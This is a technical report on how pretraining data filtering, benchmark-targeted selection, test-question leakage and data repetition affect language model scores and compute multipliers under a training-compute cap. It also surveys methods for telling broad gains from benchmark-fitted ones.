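Selecting data to raise the MMLU score nearly doubled it from close to guessing, but the model scored 12 points lower on LAMBADA and 8 points lower on TriviaQA than the model trained on unfiltered text. Five of the ten models trained on data selected for a single benchmark had a lower average score than the unfiltered model. Scores on related benchmarks rose together, so selecting for ARC-Easy also raised MMLU to 48.1. A developer could use this method to advertise a high MMLU score without training on any test questions, and a buyer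 who saw only that score wouldn't know about the lower scores on other benchmarks.

### Scores on tests outside the target

Selecting data for all ten benchmarks avoids most of these losses within the ten. The researchers then trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens and compared their average scores on the ten benchmarks with their average scores on 39 others, which cover reading comprehension, arithmetic, logic, trivia and law-school admission questions, among other things.

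| Selection | DCLM-RefinedWeb: ten benchmarks | DCLM-RefinedWeb: 39 others | Nemotron-CC: ten benchmarks | Nemotron-CC: 39 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

On DCLM-RefinedWeb, BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks gained 3.2 points on them and nothing on the other 39, which implies a compute multiplier of about 1 on those 39 tests, compared with 4.7 on its targets. Its scores on arithmetic and logic fell from 22.5 to 20.8. On Nemotron-CC, it did gain 3.5 points on the 39 tests, but the model still trailed DCLM-Baseline on those tests by 1.9 points. The researchers connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

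All 39 benchmarks come from the DCLM team's own test suite, and Li and colleagues used scores from that suite to develop DCLM-Baseline. The dataset looks like the broader filter because it did well on both groups of benchmarks, but these aren't results on unseen tests.

Aiming BETR at the 39 benchmarks and scoring the resulting model on the ten is a fairer test, because the researchers removed every overlapping benchmark and didn't revise the selection after seeing the scores. The compute multiplier over unfiltered text was 3.1 on one pool and 3.0 on the other, compared with 4.7 for the version aimed at the ten. BETR therefore gave a multiplier of about 3 without knowledge of the tests, and knowing them added a further factor of about 1.5. Even the 3 may be too high, since the 39 include a school science test much like ARC and a set of quiz-show questions much like TriviaQA. On PIQA, which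 has no close relative among the 39, the multiplier was 0.5 or less, so the model needed at least twice as much compute to match one trained on unfiltered text.

Broad gains seem to need many targets. Aiming at five benchmarks instead of one barely helped on the ten, but scores rose steadily from five to 39. Sources that people usually consider good made poor targets. Targeting Wikipedia gave an average of 55.9 over the ten, compared with 56.0 for no filter, and targeting GitHub code gave 52.3. There also seems to be no single body of good text to find. BETR aimed at the 39 scored nearly the same as DCLM-Baseline on both groups, although only 32% of their chosen documents were the same.

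### How the best retention rate changes with compute

BETR keeps 10% of tokens by default. To see whether that is right at every scale, the researchers also trained models on the top 3% and top 30% of Nemotron-CC. Keeping 3% was best below about 10^21 FLOP and keeping 10% was best around 10^22. They fitted a formula for the best percentage F at a training compute of C FLOP:

F = 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25

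This gives retention rates of 4% at 10^20 FLOP, 13% at 10^22 and 22% at 10^23. The tested rate closest to 22% is 30%, which is the figure in the paper's introduction. No run at 10^23 FLOP supports it, because the largest models in the fit took 6 × 10^21 FLOP, about a seventeenth of that, and the runs at 6 × 10^22 didn't compare retention rates.

The extrapolation also depends on the pool. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the best rate grew only as C^0.14, and the fit predicts 10% at 10^23 FLOP rather than 30%. Extending both formulas to a cap of 10^24 FLOP gives 40% for Nemotron-CC and about 14% for DCLM-RefinedWeb. Both fits predict that larger runs do best with looser filters. Most of the predicted increase comes from larger models rather than longer training. With the model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, the fit never favoured 30% over 10% below 10^24 FLOP.

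The fits assume an unlimited supply of text, which a run near the cap wouldn't have. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is 630 billion tokens, so a run of 1.8 trillion tokens would repeat it about three times. A developer might have to keep more text for that reason alone.

### Filters that pick up leaked test questions

People also copy benchmark questions into study sites, code repositories and online discussions. If a crawler collects these copies, they contaminate the training text, and a model may answer the questions from memory. A filter can make this worse, since a classifier that scores clear questions with worked answers highly will also score leaked test questions highly.

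Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Gaperon*, a paper on a family of French-English models of the same name from the French research institute Inria. They wrote out 35 benchmark questions with their answers, each as a separate document: 15 from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and 10 from GPQA (graduate-level science). They hid these among 99,965 documents from FineWeb and had four quality classifiers rank all 100,000.

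DCLM's classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5% of documents. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them high, but the Gaperon team's classifier, trained on grades for general qualities such as accuracy and clarity, didn't favour them much. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents and that includes all the leaked questions, each question's share of the training text grows 20-fold. At DCLM's retention rate of 10%, it grows 10-fold. The experiment measured how the classifiers ranked the questions, not what a model would learn from them. Real leaked questions also often appear inside longer pages, which a classifier might score differently.

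Some evidence suggests that data filters can favor pages containing benchmark questions. Godey and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo 1 and OLMo 2, two generations of fully open language models, for exact copies of MMLU questions. They found about 1% of the questions in OLMo 1's text and 24% in OLMo 2's, which includes pages chosen by DCLM's classifier. One educational website in DCLM's data had published much of MMLU's electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations. The 24% is a rough estimate because it counts some generic questions, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and misses leaked questions with different formatting. The two models' training texts also differ in more than the filter, so the filter may not explain the whole increase.

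OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model did 6.2 points better on the 24% of MMLU questions found in its training text than on the rest. If leaks caused all of that difference, they would have raised its overall MMLU score by about 1.5 points. They probably caused less. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on different and undisclosed data, also did better on those questions than on the rest, by 8.4 points, and so did Gaperon's main 8-billion-parameter model, by 6.2 points. Either the same questions leaked into all three models' training data or they are easier than the others. Even 1.5 points would be small next to the 13.5-point MMLU gap between DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu.

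Removing the overlap directly also had little effect on scores. The BETR researchers searched DCLM-RefinedWeb for runs of 8 to 13 words shared with the test questions, and cut out each match along with up to 200 characters on either side. Models trained on the cleaned text averaged 62.3, against 62.5 without the cleaning, which is within the variation between runs. Aiming BETR at the test questions instead of the training questions gave 62.4. The researchers didn't clean Nemotron-CC, because word matching can't find leaked questions that a language model has rephrased.

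*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a wider audit that searched samples of four datasets for 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items matched anything in any sample. BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SciQ and MMLU matched more often, most of all in FineWeb-Edu, but the matches were shared passages, not leaked answers. In the DCLM comparison, dropping the 161 overlapping items out of 36,934 changed the lead of the paper's own filter over random selection from 3.11 points to 3.16, so contamination evidently doesn't explain the filter's gain.

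Godey and colleagues also measured the effects of deliberately training on test questions. They continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on a mix that included whole test sets. It scored 65% on MMLU, against 52% for a version trained only on the benchmarks' training sets. To match the scores of Qwen2 7B, a Chinese open model, they had to make test questions 16% of the mix, far more than could leak by accident. With only 8% of the mix drawn from the tests, the model also improved from 39% to 55% on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions that wasn't in the mix. Its score hardly changed on another unseen test, of whether one sentence follows from another. A language model judge rated its writing about half a point lower on a five-point scale for coherence, style and originality.

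The Gaperon team chose not to remove benchmark questions from the models' ordinary training text. The team explains that it would have to compare its models with closed ones, whose data nobody can check, and with open ones whose developers hadn't thoroughly removed such questions. A developer who removes them when others don't gets a more accurate score but a lower one.

### Better models or inflated scores

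On one reading of these results, matching training text to tasks people value makes better models. Every choice of training data favours some uses over others. Even a model trained on unfiltered web pages becomes good at predicting spam and navigation menus. People wrote ARC and MMLU to measure knowledge they care about, and a model that correctly answers more science questions it hasn't seen does know more science. Using BETR to select data for 39 benchmarks also raised scores on ten others. Some of the gain may come from removing bad text instead of from matching. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* finds that quality filters work by discarding the worst text, not because the remaining text resembles the good examples. A model trained without garbled pages should do better on almost any test.

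The opposing reading is that choosing text for its similarity to benchmark questions raises the score faster than the ability being tested, because the questions are only a small sample of that ability. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) treats this as a type of contamination, citing studies in which training on text merely similar to the test questions inflated scores. On that view, BETR's result on DCLM-RefinedWeb, with a multiplier of 4.7 on ten tests and about 1 on 39 others, is an example of inflation.

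The readings differ mostly in how they use the score. For someone who wants a model to answer school science questions, a filter with a multiplier of 10 on ARC-Easy is a real improvement. Someone who sets a compute cap uses the score as a sign of general ability, including abilities that no common benchmark covers, and for that purpose even the blind trial's multiplier of 3 is uncertain. The BETR researchers tested only English text and didn't check whether the gains survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

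Gaperon is an attempt to avoid filtering fitted to benchmarks, and its results are mixed. Its main 8-billion-parameter model scored 52% on MMLU, against 63% for OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model. But when Llama 3.3 70B judged how well models continued the abstracts of recent research papers, it rated a later version of the Gaperon model above both OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. Godey and colleagues conclude that benchmarks alone can miss what a model does well in a field. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, because about a quarter to two-fifths of Gaperon's training text was French, and its English web text included FineWeb-Edu alongside pages selected by the team's own classifier. In an earlier trial on 50 billion tokens, the strictest setting of that classifier and FineWeb-Edu gave the two best average scores on five common benchmarks, so the filter may not be the reason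 for Gaperon's lower MMLU score.

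## Whether the gains last as training compute grows

Nearly all the compute multipliers measured so far come from training runs below 10^23 FLOP. A filter's advantage can change as training compute grows, so these multipliers may not hold for the runs that a cap of 10^24 FLOP would restrict.

A strict filter can leave too little text for a large run. A developer who keeps the best 1% of a trillion-token pool has 10 billion tokens, enough to train a 500-million-parameter model at the near-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. A run at the cap, with 1.8 trillion tokens, would go through that text about 180 times. The filtered data can also contain less unique text than its token count suggests. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) applied DCLM-Baseline's recipe to a small pool and found that 33% of the result was near-duplicates. With 20 times as much crawl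 data, the share was 83%. A small experiment therefore trains mostly on unique pages, while a large run using the same recipe repeats many pages.

Larger models may also tolerate more noise, which could explain why the best retention rate rose with model size in the BETR experiments. Perhaps a small model has little capacity to spare for noisy pages, while a larger one can still learn the rare facts in them, but the experiments didn't test this.

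### Advancement and acceleration

*Advancement or Acceleration?* distinguishes two effects that a single comparison of scores mixes together. A curation method can have one or both of these effects on a model's loss on target text, the text on which the developer wants it to do well. Curation gives advancement if it lowers the loss that the model approaches as the number of training examples grows without limit. It gives acceleration at a particular loss if the model reaches that loss with fewer examples than it would on uncurated data. For a fixed model size, the ratio of the two example counts is the compute multiplier at that loss.

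The paper studies the difference in the perceptron, a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and assigns one of two classes according to the sign of the sum. One fixed perceptron, the teacher, labels random examples, and another, the student, learns from them.

To study mixtures, the researchers used two sources with unrelated teachers and made one source harder by adding noise unrelated to the labels to its inputs. When the target weighted both sources equally, giving the harder source more than half the examples lowered the student's loss at small budgets. This advantage disappeared as the budget grew, and an even split became best. When the target favoured one source, the best split at a large budget matched the target's proportions, regardless of how hard each source was.

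To study selection, they gave the target its own teacher, at an angle φ to the one that labelled the training examples. When φ was zero, no filter beat keeping every example. When φ was above zero, a student trained on all the examples ended up copying the teacher that labelled them, and misclassified a share φ/π of the target examples. A filter that dropped examples on which the teachers disagreed left the student halfway between them, with an error of φ/2π. At 60 degrees, the filter cuts the error from 33% to 17%, and training on more unfiltered examples never brings the error down to the filtered level.

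Training on uncurated data minimises the average loss on that data. If the target text comes from the same distribution, this also minimises the target loss, so no other choice of data can do better. Curation can lower the final loss on the target text only when the training and target distributions differ and some available choice of text reduces the difference. This argument assumes unlimited examples and a training process that finds the minimum, and no real run has either.

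### The Δ-diagnostic

Nobody can observe the difference between two text distributions directly, so the paper proposes a measurement that takes one training run on uncurated data. If the training text matches the target, the model should predict both about equally well. For each part j of the target, the researchers calculate:

d_j = (target weight × target loss) − Σ_k (training weight × training loss)

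The sum is over the training sources k that correspond to part j. The training loss comes from text the model has already trained on, so the measure also reflects memorisation of repeated pages.

As DoReMi does with excess loss, the researchers use a reference model to allow for text that is hard to predict. They measure d_j for that model too, and add up the absolute differences:

Δ = Σ_j |d_j(trained model) − d_j(reference model)|

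Suppose the target loss is 3.0 and the training loss is 2.5, so d is 0.5. If the reference model has losses of 2.9 and 2.6 on the same texts, its d is 0.3, and Δ is 0.2. The researchers treat Δ as a sign of possible advancement if it is more than three standard deviations above its value in a test with no gap. A value near zero doesn't rule out a gap, since different texts can give the same loss.

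The reference model should not have trained on the same text as the model under test. For the mixture experiments, the researchers used Pythia-160M, an open model trained on the Pile, as the reference. The Pile shares sources such as arXiv and Wikipedia with their training data, so the two models probably trained on some of the same text.

### Tests with and without a gap

The researchers trained 160-million-parameter models on the seven SlimPajama sources for 40,000 steps, or about 655 million tokens. They compared equal weights with five learned methods: RegMix, Aioli, DoGE, Skill-It and TANDEM, which several of the researchers had developed. They then compared equal weights with TANDEM again, using 1.1-billion-parameter models. The table gives perplexity on the target, where lower is better.

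| Setting | Δ | Equal weights, 160M | Five learned methods, 160M | TANDEM's gain, 160M | TANDEM's gain, 1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and target weights match | 0.076 | 19.71 | 19.66 to 20.17 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Target is Common Crawl, which is absent from the training text | 0.468 | 49.19 | 40.17 to 41.08 | 8.95 | 5.31 |
| Only 300 million tokens of text available | 0.649 | 28.60 | 26.02 to 28.24 | 2.58 | 2.29 |

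In the matched setting, most final differences were about as small as the spread between repeated runs. RegMix led by 3.5 points partway through training, but its lead disappeared by the end. When Common Crawl was the target, every learned method beat equal weights by at least eight points, mainly because the training sources included C4, a related web dataset, and giving it more weight helped.

In the last setting, small sources such as Wikipedia ran out, and equal weights repeated them until the model overfitted. Learned weights did better by using those sources less. The gap comes from repeating limited text, so it would tend to widen in larger runs on a fixed collection. Consistent with this, Δ rose from 0.041 a twentieth of the way through training to 0.649 halfway through.

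These runs are weak evidence about whether the gains last to the end of a full training run. They used about four tokens per parameter at 160 million parameters and 0.6 at 1.1 billion, far below the near-optimal 20. The 1.1-billion-parameter runs took about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, over 200,000 times less than a cap of 10^24. With Common Crawl as the target, the gain, measured as a difference in loss, was also about 30% smaller in the larger model.

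To test selection, the researchers continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on a pool of 5 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Each filter kept 60% of the pool. When the target was more text of the same kind (Δ of 0.016), training on the whole pool gave an average of 17.2% on eight mathematics tests, a random 60% gave 16.4%, and the five filters gave 14.3% to 17.5%. The researchers then changed only the target, to a mix of mathematics questions with worked answers (Δ of 0.158). The two filters that used the target to choose text reached 27.1% and 31.3%, and the three that ignored it gained nothing. With targets that blended the two kinds of text, the best filter's gain over the whole pool rose with Δ, from 0.3 to 14.1 points.

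### Why a lasting gain can still be narrow

If a filter helps by matching the training data to a target, its gain can persist at larger scale and still be specific to that target. For example, the best of the mathematics filters raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 4.3% to 21.2%, but raised the score on the science and mathematics parts of MMLU only from 20.4% to 20.8%. Both MMLU scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence either way.

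*Advancement or Acceleration?* counts both DCLM's filter and BETR as methods that advance a model by moving training text towards a target. On this account, BETR's gains on its ten target benchmarks should last in larger runs. But on the lightly cleaned web pool, BETR had a multiplier of only about 1 on 39 other tests when aimed at those ten. Repeating the experiment with ten times the compute might confirm that the gain on the ten lasts, without making it more general. The Δ-diagnostic also depends on someone first choosing a target. A developer can use it to decide whether curation is worth trying for a given purpose, but a regulator concerned with abilities that no test covers has no target text to measure against.

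Conversely, removing garbled pages might help a model learn almost everything faster without improving its final performance on any target. That would be a general gain, so it would count as acceleration.

### A fading lead can leave the multiplier unchanged

When better data only accelerates training, its lead in scores fades as training compute grows, but its compute multiplier may not. Suppose that one token of the new data is always worth two tokens of the old. With more training, both models approach the same loss and the difference between them shrinks towards zero, but the old data still needs twice as many tokens to reach any given loss. A developer under a compute cap never trains long enough for the difference to vanish, so for that developer acceleration can be worth as much as advancement, which lowers the loss that the model eventually approaches.

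Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, propose a formula that describes this case. It adds a quality term Q, between 0 and 1, to the formula for loss that the BETR researchers also fitted:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

Quality affects only the last term, which shrinks as D grows, so the formula assumes that better data can produce acceleration but not advancement. To fit it, Subramanyam and colleagues trained small language models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of C4. They damaged 0% to 50% of the documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones, and Q is the share of undamaged documents. The fitted values were about 0.396 for β and 0.401 for γ.

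With half the documents damaged, these values imply an extra loss of 0.31 at 100 million tokens and 0.05 at 10 billion. The gap shrinks by a factor of six, but at both sizes the damaged data still requires about twice as many tokens as clean text to reach the same loss. In general, D tokens of quality Q are equivalent to D × Q^(γ/β) clean ones.

How fast the effective amount of data falls with quality depends on γ/β, not on γ alone. For language modelling γ/β is almost exactly 1, so the two fall at about the same rate. A corpus with a fifth of its documents damaged therefore trains a model about as well as the undamaged documents would alone, and dropping the damaged ones would save 20% of the compute, a multiplier of 1.25. Subramanyam and colleagues instead conclude from γ being below 1 that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than quality, which would make models robust to noise.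 Their separate translation experiments, where γ/β is about 0.7, do support that claim.

The evidence behind the formula is limited. Random token swaps differ from the advertisements and keyword lists that real filters remove. Each task used only one model size, so the experiments can't show whether larger models tolerate more noise. Also, 10 billion tokens is less than 1% of the tokens in a run at the cap.

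### How far developers can repeat good text

A developer who runs out of filtered text can loosen the filter or repeat the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that, for a fixed amount of compute, up to about four passes over a dataset (epochs) were nearly as good as fresh text, which challenged earlier advice to train on each page only once. Returns diminished after that.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the diminishing returns more precisely. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on web text for 1 to 16 epochs, and compared each with models of the same size trained once on fresh text. For a run of R epochs over U unique tokens, they found the amount of fresh text, U_eq, that gives the same loss in one epoch. The value of a repeated token is then:

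η = (U_eq − U) / (RU − U)

If four epochs over 1 billion tokens match one epoch over 3.1 billion, η is 2.1/3, or 0.7. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh ones at every budget. At eight epochs, repeated tokens were worth nothing on average in runs with five tokens per parameter, and still about 0.65 in runs with 300. The number of epochs at which the average value falls to one half was roughly:

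R_c = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This number hardly depends on model size when D/N stays the same. But if a developer trains larger and larger models on one fixed dataset, each model has less text per parameter. Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs then fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. Some theory supports repeating larger datasets more. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, that early epochs help as much as fresh data and that the useful number of epochs grows with the size of the dataset.

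Fang and colleagues tested whether repeating good, filtered text beats training on fresh ordinary text. They compared ten epochs over a sample of DCLM-Baseline with one epoch over RefinedWeb-style text, the collection ten times larger from which DCLM's classifier picks its pages. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, which takes 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. One epoch over DCLM-Baseline text gave a CORE score of 55.0, while ten epochs over a tenth as much text gave 48.9. Doubling the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and discourages memorisation, raised the ten-epoch score to 52.3, higher than the score for one epoch over the RefinedWeb-style text.

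They also found that runs with many tokens per parameter gained more from the filtered text. They caution that if text were much scarcer than compute, training on the larger collection a couple of times would probably beat training on DCLM-Baseline many times.

Developers can also repeat only the best pages. When Fang and colleagues selected 138 billion tokens from the full 3.8 trillion, using each of the best documents once worked best. When they had only 280 billion to choose from, with duplicates left in, the best method repeated better documents more often, up to five times, and included some weaker ones for variety. This raised the CORE score from 34.1 to 41.2. The best selection method therefore depended on how much text was available, which a small experiment with plenty of text wouldn't reveal.

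Clear evidence that training on filtered data can eventually give worse results than training on unfiltered data comes from models that match images to captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) started with 128 million image-caption pairs and kept the best 10%. When training used 128 million samples, the model trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tests. Beyond about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered set gave better results. These models learn by comparing images and captions across a batch, so the crossover point may not apply to language models.

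Repetition also explains why some learned mixtures fail at larger scale, as RegMix's did with the Enron emails. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed FineWeb with WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from high-quality Wikipedia articles. If WikiText makes up 20% of a 10-billion-token run, the model sees it 17 times. In a trial run a sixteenth as long, with the same share, the model sees it only about once. They fix this by also cutting WikiText to a sixteenth of its size for the trial, so the model again sees it 17 times.

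For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the uncorrected trial was off by 0.85 on the share of FineWeb, and the corrected trial by 0.10. The correction did worse for the smallest model, and trials at several lengths could do as well without it but took more compute. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes a simpler safeguard, limiting each source's weight so that the full run can't repeat it too often. Some methods allow no repeats, and another allows four epochs.

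### Models trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP

The table shows four ways to split 10^24 FLOP between parameters and tokens. It combines C = 6ND with the sizes of two filtered datasets and the formula for R_c.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Epochs over DCLM-Baseline | Epochs over FineWeb-Edu | Epochs at which a repeat is worth half (R_c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
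| 40 billion | 4.2 trillion | 104 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| 24 billion | 6.9 trillion | 289 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 8 billion | 20.8 trillion | 2,600 | 5.5 | 16 | 17.8 |

At the near-optimal ratio, the capped model barely exhausts even the smaller dataset. It would need 1.8 trillion tokens, close to the 1.4 trillion at which the BETR researchers compared filters and found that they still helped. A shortage of good text therefore seems unlikely to erase the gains from filtering under this cap. Model size is the larger uncertainty, because the filter comparisons stopped at 12.6 billion parameters and nobody has published one at 91 billion. If larger models tolerate more noise, the multiplier at the cap would be smaller than the published ones.

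A developer who trains a small model for much longer, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B, could run short of good text. In the last row, the developer would have to repeat FineWeb-Edu 16 times, about the point where repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones. That estimate applies the formula far beyond the 300 tokens per parameter that Chai and Xiong tested.

DCLM-Baseline looks safer, but only if its pages are unique. If 83% of its tokens were duplicates, it would contain about 650 billion unique tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter model would train on each about 32 times. A looser filter would then probably do better, but with a smaller multiplier. The 91-billion-parameter model would train on each unique token about three times, which is well within the useful range.

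Without a cap on training compute, text would run short much sooner. A near-optimal run at 10^26 FLOP uses about 18 trillion tokens, or 14 epochs over FineWeb-Edu, but repeated text is worth only half as much as new text after about five or six epochs. A cap of 10^24 FLOP therefore keeps developers at a scale where strict filters still leave enough text. Lowering the cap would push them further into that range, since in the BETR fits, stricter filters do better at lower compute. Developers might then recover part of what they lost to the lower cap through curation.

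## Tests that tell a broad gain from a benchmark-fitted one

A filter that still helps at a cap of 10^24 FLOP may help only on the benchmarks its makers used to tune it. To find out, researchers train models that differ only in their data and compare them on something not used in the curation. They can do this in several ways, each of which misses some kind of benchmark fitting.

### Unseen tests, new questions and cleaned text

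The simplest precaution is to choose the tests before curation starts and look at the scores only after it ends, which takes discipline but no extra compute. The trial that aimed BETR at 39 benchmarks and scored it on ten others worked this way. A gain on such tests shows that a filter helps beyond the benchmarks it was aimed at. But a team can use the tests this way only once, because if it reads the scores and then improves its filter, it has tuned on them. An unseen test can also closely resemble a seen one, as school science tests resemble each other.

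Private or newly written questions guard against leaks because nobody can have copied them onto the web. Epoch AI's capabilities index includes scores on a private part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 8% on that part. The models that researchers train to compare datasets are far weaker, so they would need easier questions, and many of them. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 50%, a score has a standard error of 5 points. If scores rise ten points per tenfold increase in compute, a 5-point error changes the estimated compute multiplier by a factor of 3.2. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 2,500 questions.

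Keeping test questions secret doesn't prevent fitting either. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, matching the data to published practice questions worked as well as matching it to the test questions. Anyone who knows the subject and format of a private test could do the same. New questions therefore detect fitting only if they also test something different. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests looking for an uncontaminated test of something unusual, but adds that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret. A researcher comparing two datasets can check, because they have both.

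Researchers can test whether leaked questions explain a gain by removing the overlapping passages from the training data and training the model again, as the BETR team did. This requires the full training text and one more training run. A large drop in the score would suggest that the model had memorised answers. The drop for BETR was negligible, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for its gain. However, this test leaves rephrased questions in the data, and a filter that picks pages on exactly the subjects of a benchmark would keep its gain after the overlapping passages were removed.

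### Areas outside the target

Two datasets can produce the same average score for very different reasons. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models on nine datasets with identical settings. One of them, MixtureVitae, combines mostly permissively licensed text with code, mathematics, instructions and a lot of machine-generated text. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on it for 300 billion tokens nearly matched the equivalent FineWeb-Edu model on the average of 11 tests.

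| Test (accuracy, %) | FineWeb-Edu | MixtureVitae |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26 | 39 |
| CommonSenseQA | 21 | 49 |
| Average of the other nine | 64 | 59 |
| Average of all 11 | 57 | 56 |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU and 20% on CommonSenseQA, so the FineWeb-Edu model was barely above chance on both. Nezhurina and colleagues think scores on these two tests are sensitive to instruction-like text in the training data, so part of the MixtureVitae model's lead may come from having learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. A developer who looked only at MMLU would choose MixtureVitae, which leads by 13 points there, but FineWeb-Edu leads by five when both tests are left out.

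Checking whether a gain extends to code, other languages, rare facts and long documents requires tests in each area and models that score above chance on them. Small models solve very few programming problems, and *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that their accuracy on two programming tests was nearly useless for predicting which dataset would be better for a larger model. Comparing the probabilities that the small models gave to the correct solutions identified the better dataset about 80% of the time. Switching to this measure didn't help on two mathematics tests.

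Recall of rare facts is easier to test, and the losses can be large. When the BETR researchers targeted HellaSwag alone, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 33.7% to 15.6%. Testing performance on long documents requires separate training runs, because the comparison models are usually trained on short passages. Nezhurina and colleagues used a context length of 4,096 tokens for their main models and ran extra experiments at 8,192 and 16,384.

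No list of areas is complete, and a developer can target everything on a published list. This is less of a problem if the list is long, because BETR's gains on unseen tests grew as the researchers added targets.

### Loss on a fixed text

Loss on a fixed collection of text can be measured without test questions, and even tiny models give a usable result, but it is hard to find a collection that favours none of the datasets being compared. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 versions of pretraining data, mainly by loss on held-out text from the Pile. Ten of the 23 were mixtures of Pile sources, which probably gave them an advantage.

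Any fixed collection also weights its sources, and different weights can reverse the result. The table compares equal weights with DoGE, one of the learned methods in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, using that paper's perplexities (lower is better) for models with 160 million parameters.

| Text | Equal weights | DoGE |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 42.7 | 36.8 |
| C4 | 49.7 | 42.4 |
| Books | 39.6 | 35.5 |
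| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 23.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| arXiv | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| GitHub | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Average | 19.7 | 20.2 |

DoGE lowers perplexity by 14% on Common Crawl pages but raises it by 30% on GitHub code, so whether it appears to help depends on which one is used as the fixed text. Reporting each source separately avoids that choice, but it doesn't show which differences affect what a model can do. D4, for example, worsened perplexity on web pages but raised test accuracy.

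### Scores after later training

Most people only use a model after its later training, and an advantage from pretraining can disappear at that stage. If the MixtureVitae model leads on MMLU because it is familiar with question formats, instruction training might give the FineWeb-Edu model the same familiarity. Researchers can test this by putting both models through the same later training and scoring them again. The result can mislead if that training suits one model better, so they should tune it for each.

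The BETR researchers stopped before this step, while the Olmo 3 team included it when choosing a mix. There is little public evidence on later training. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that there is too little public data on the compute used for later training to work out a trend, and that existing estimates of software progress don't fully capture gains from it.

### How well small runs predict larger ones

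These tests use models much smaller than those a cap would restrict, so they are informative only if the dataset that does better at small scale also does better at large scale. Magnusson and colleagues measured how often that holds. They prepared 25 versions of pretraining text with different sources, deduplication and filters. On each version, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size, 1,050 models in total. They budgeted 100 training tokens per parameter for every model, but stopped most of the repeat runs a quarter of the way through.

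Magnusson and colleagues then checked, for each pair of datasets, whether results from small models predicted which dataset would have the higher average over ten tests at 1 billion parameters. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters, which take about 2% as much compute, were right about 80% of the time, so they would be wrong for about 60 of the 300 possible pairs. They also tried eight ways of fitting curves through results from several model sizes and extrapolating, but none did better than ranking the datasets at a single size.

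Some of the wrong choices come from noise, since scores for the same 1-billion-parameter model could vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. Others seem to come from datasets whose curves cross. Tiny models predicted the ranking well on ARC-Easy, but HellaSwag needed much more compute, and Social IQA was hard to predict at every size. A developer who tunes data with small runs therefore gets a clear early signal on school science questions, where filters already show their largest gains.

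Training settings can also reverse a comparison. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM-Baseline and on a more strictly deduplicated version. DCLM-Baseline won at one learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters) and lost at a slightly higher one. They explain this with an approximation for how much one training step changes the loss on test text:

change in loss ≈ −η (g_test · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

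η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss on the training text, g_test is the gradient on the test text, and H describes how the test loss curves. The first term is larger when the two texts push the parameters in the same direction. Suppose g_test · g is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.9 for dataset B, and gᵀHg is 8 for A and 4 for B. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0088, so A looks better. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07.

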